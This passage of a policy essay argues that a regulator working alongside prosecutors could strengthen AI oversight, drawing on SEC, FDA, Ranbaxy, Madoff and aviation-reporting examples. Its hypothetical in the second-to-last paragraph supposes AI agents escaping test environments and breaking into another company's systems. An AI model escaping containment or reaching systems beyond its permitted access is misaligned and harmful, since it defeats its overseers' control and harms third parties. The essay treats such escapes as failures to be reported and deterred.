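In the securities and drug industries, companies face both a regulator and the threat of prosecution. The SEC requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and it can examine investment advisers' records without suspecting a crime. When its staff find signs of deliberate fraud, they can send the evidence to the Justice Department. In the case of Nate, the shopping app that falsely claimed to use AI, the two agencies announced their charges together (Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault, in *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*). The SEC can ask a court to ban an executive from running a listed company, and prosecutors can seek a prison sentence.

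The SEC can share its files with prosecutors, but grand jury secrecy usually prevents prosecutors from telling the SEC what they learn. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a case about mislabeled health products, the Supreme Court let prosecutors use answers that a company had given in a civil case. The Court suggested that it might have ruled differently if the government had brought the civil case only to collect evidence for a prosecution.

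A former employee of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, told the Food and Drug Administration that the company had invented test data, and inspectors later found serious problems at its factories. In 2008 the agency blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy products without having to prove that anyone had intended a crime. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felonies that included lying to the agency about its tests, and the company paid $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. The guilty plea came about five years after the import ban, so patients would have had much less protection if the government had relied on prosecution alone.

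Both agencies can also fail. The SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment business from 1992 but did not uncover his fraud, which collapsed in 2008. A judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison, but by then thousands of people had lost their savings.

An AI regulator could make prosecutors' work easier. Suppose Congress required developers to report every agent that escapes its test environment, and a manager who knew of an escape told the regulator there had been none. Prosecutors could charge the manager with making a false statement without proving that anyone wanted the agent to break into another company's systems.

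Companies might then record and investigate less for fear of what prosecutors would read. Aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly, but the protection does not cover crimes. An AI agency could offer developers similar terms for unintended escapes.
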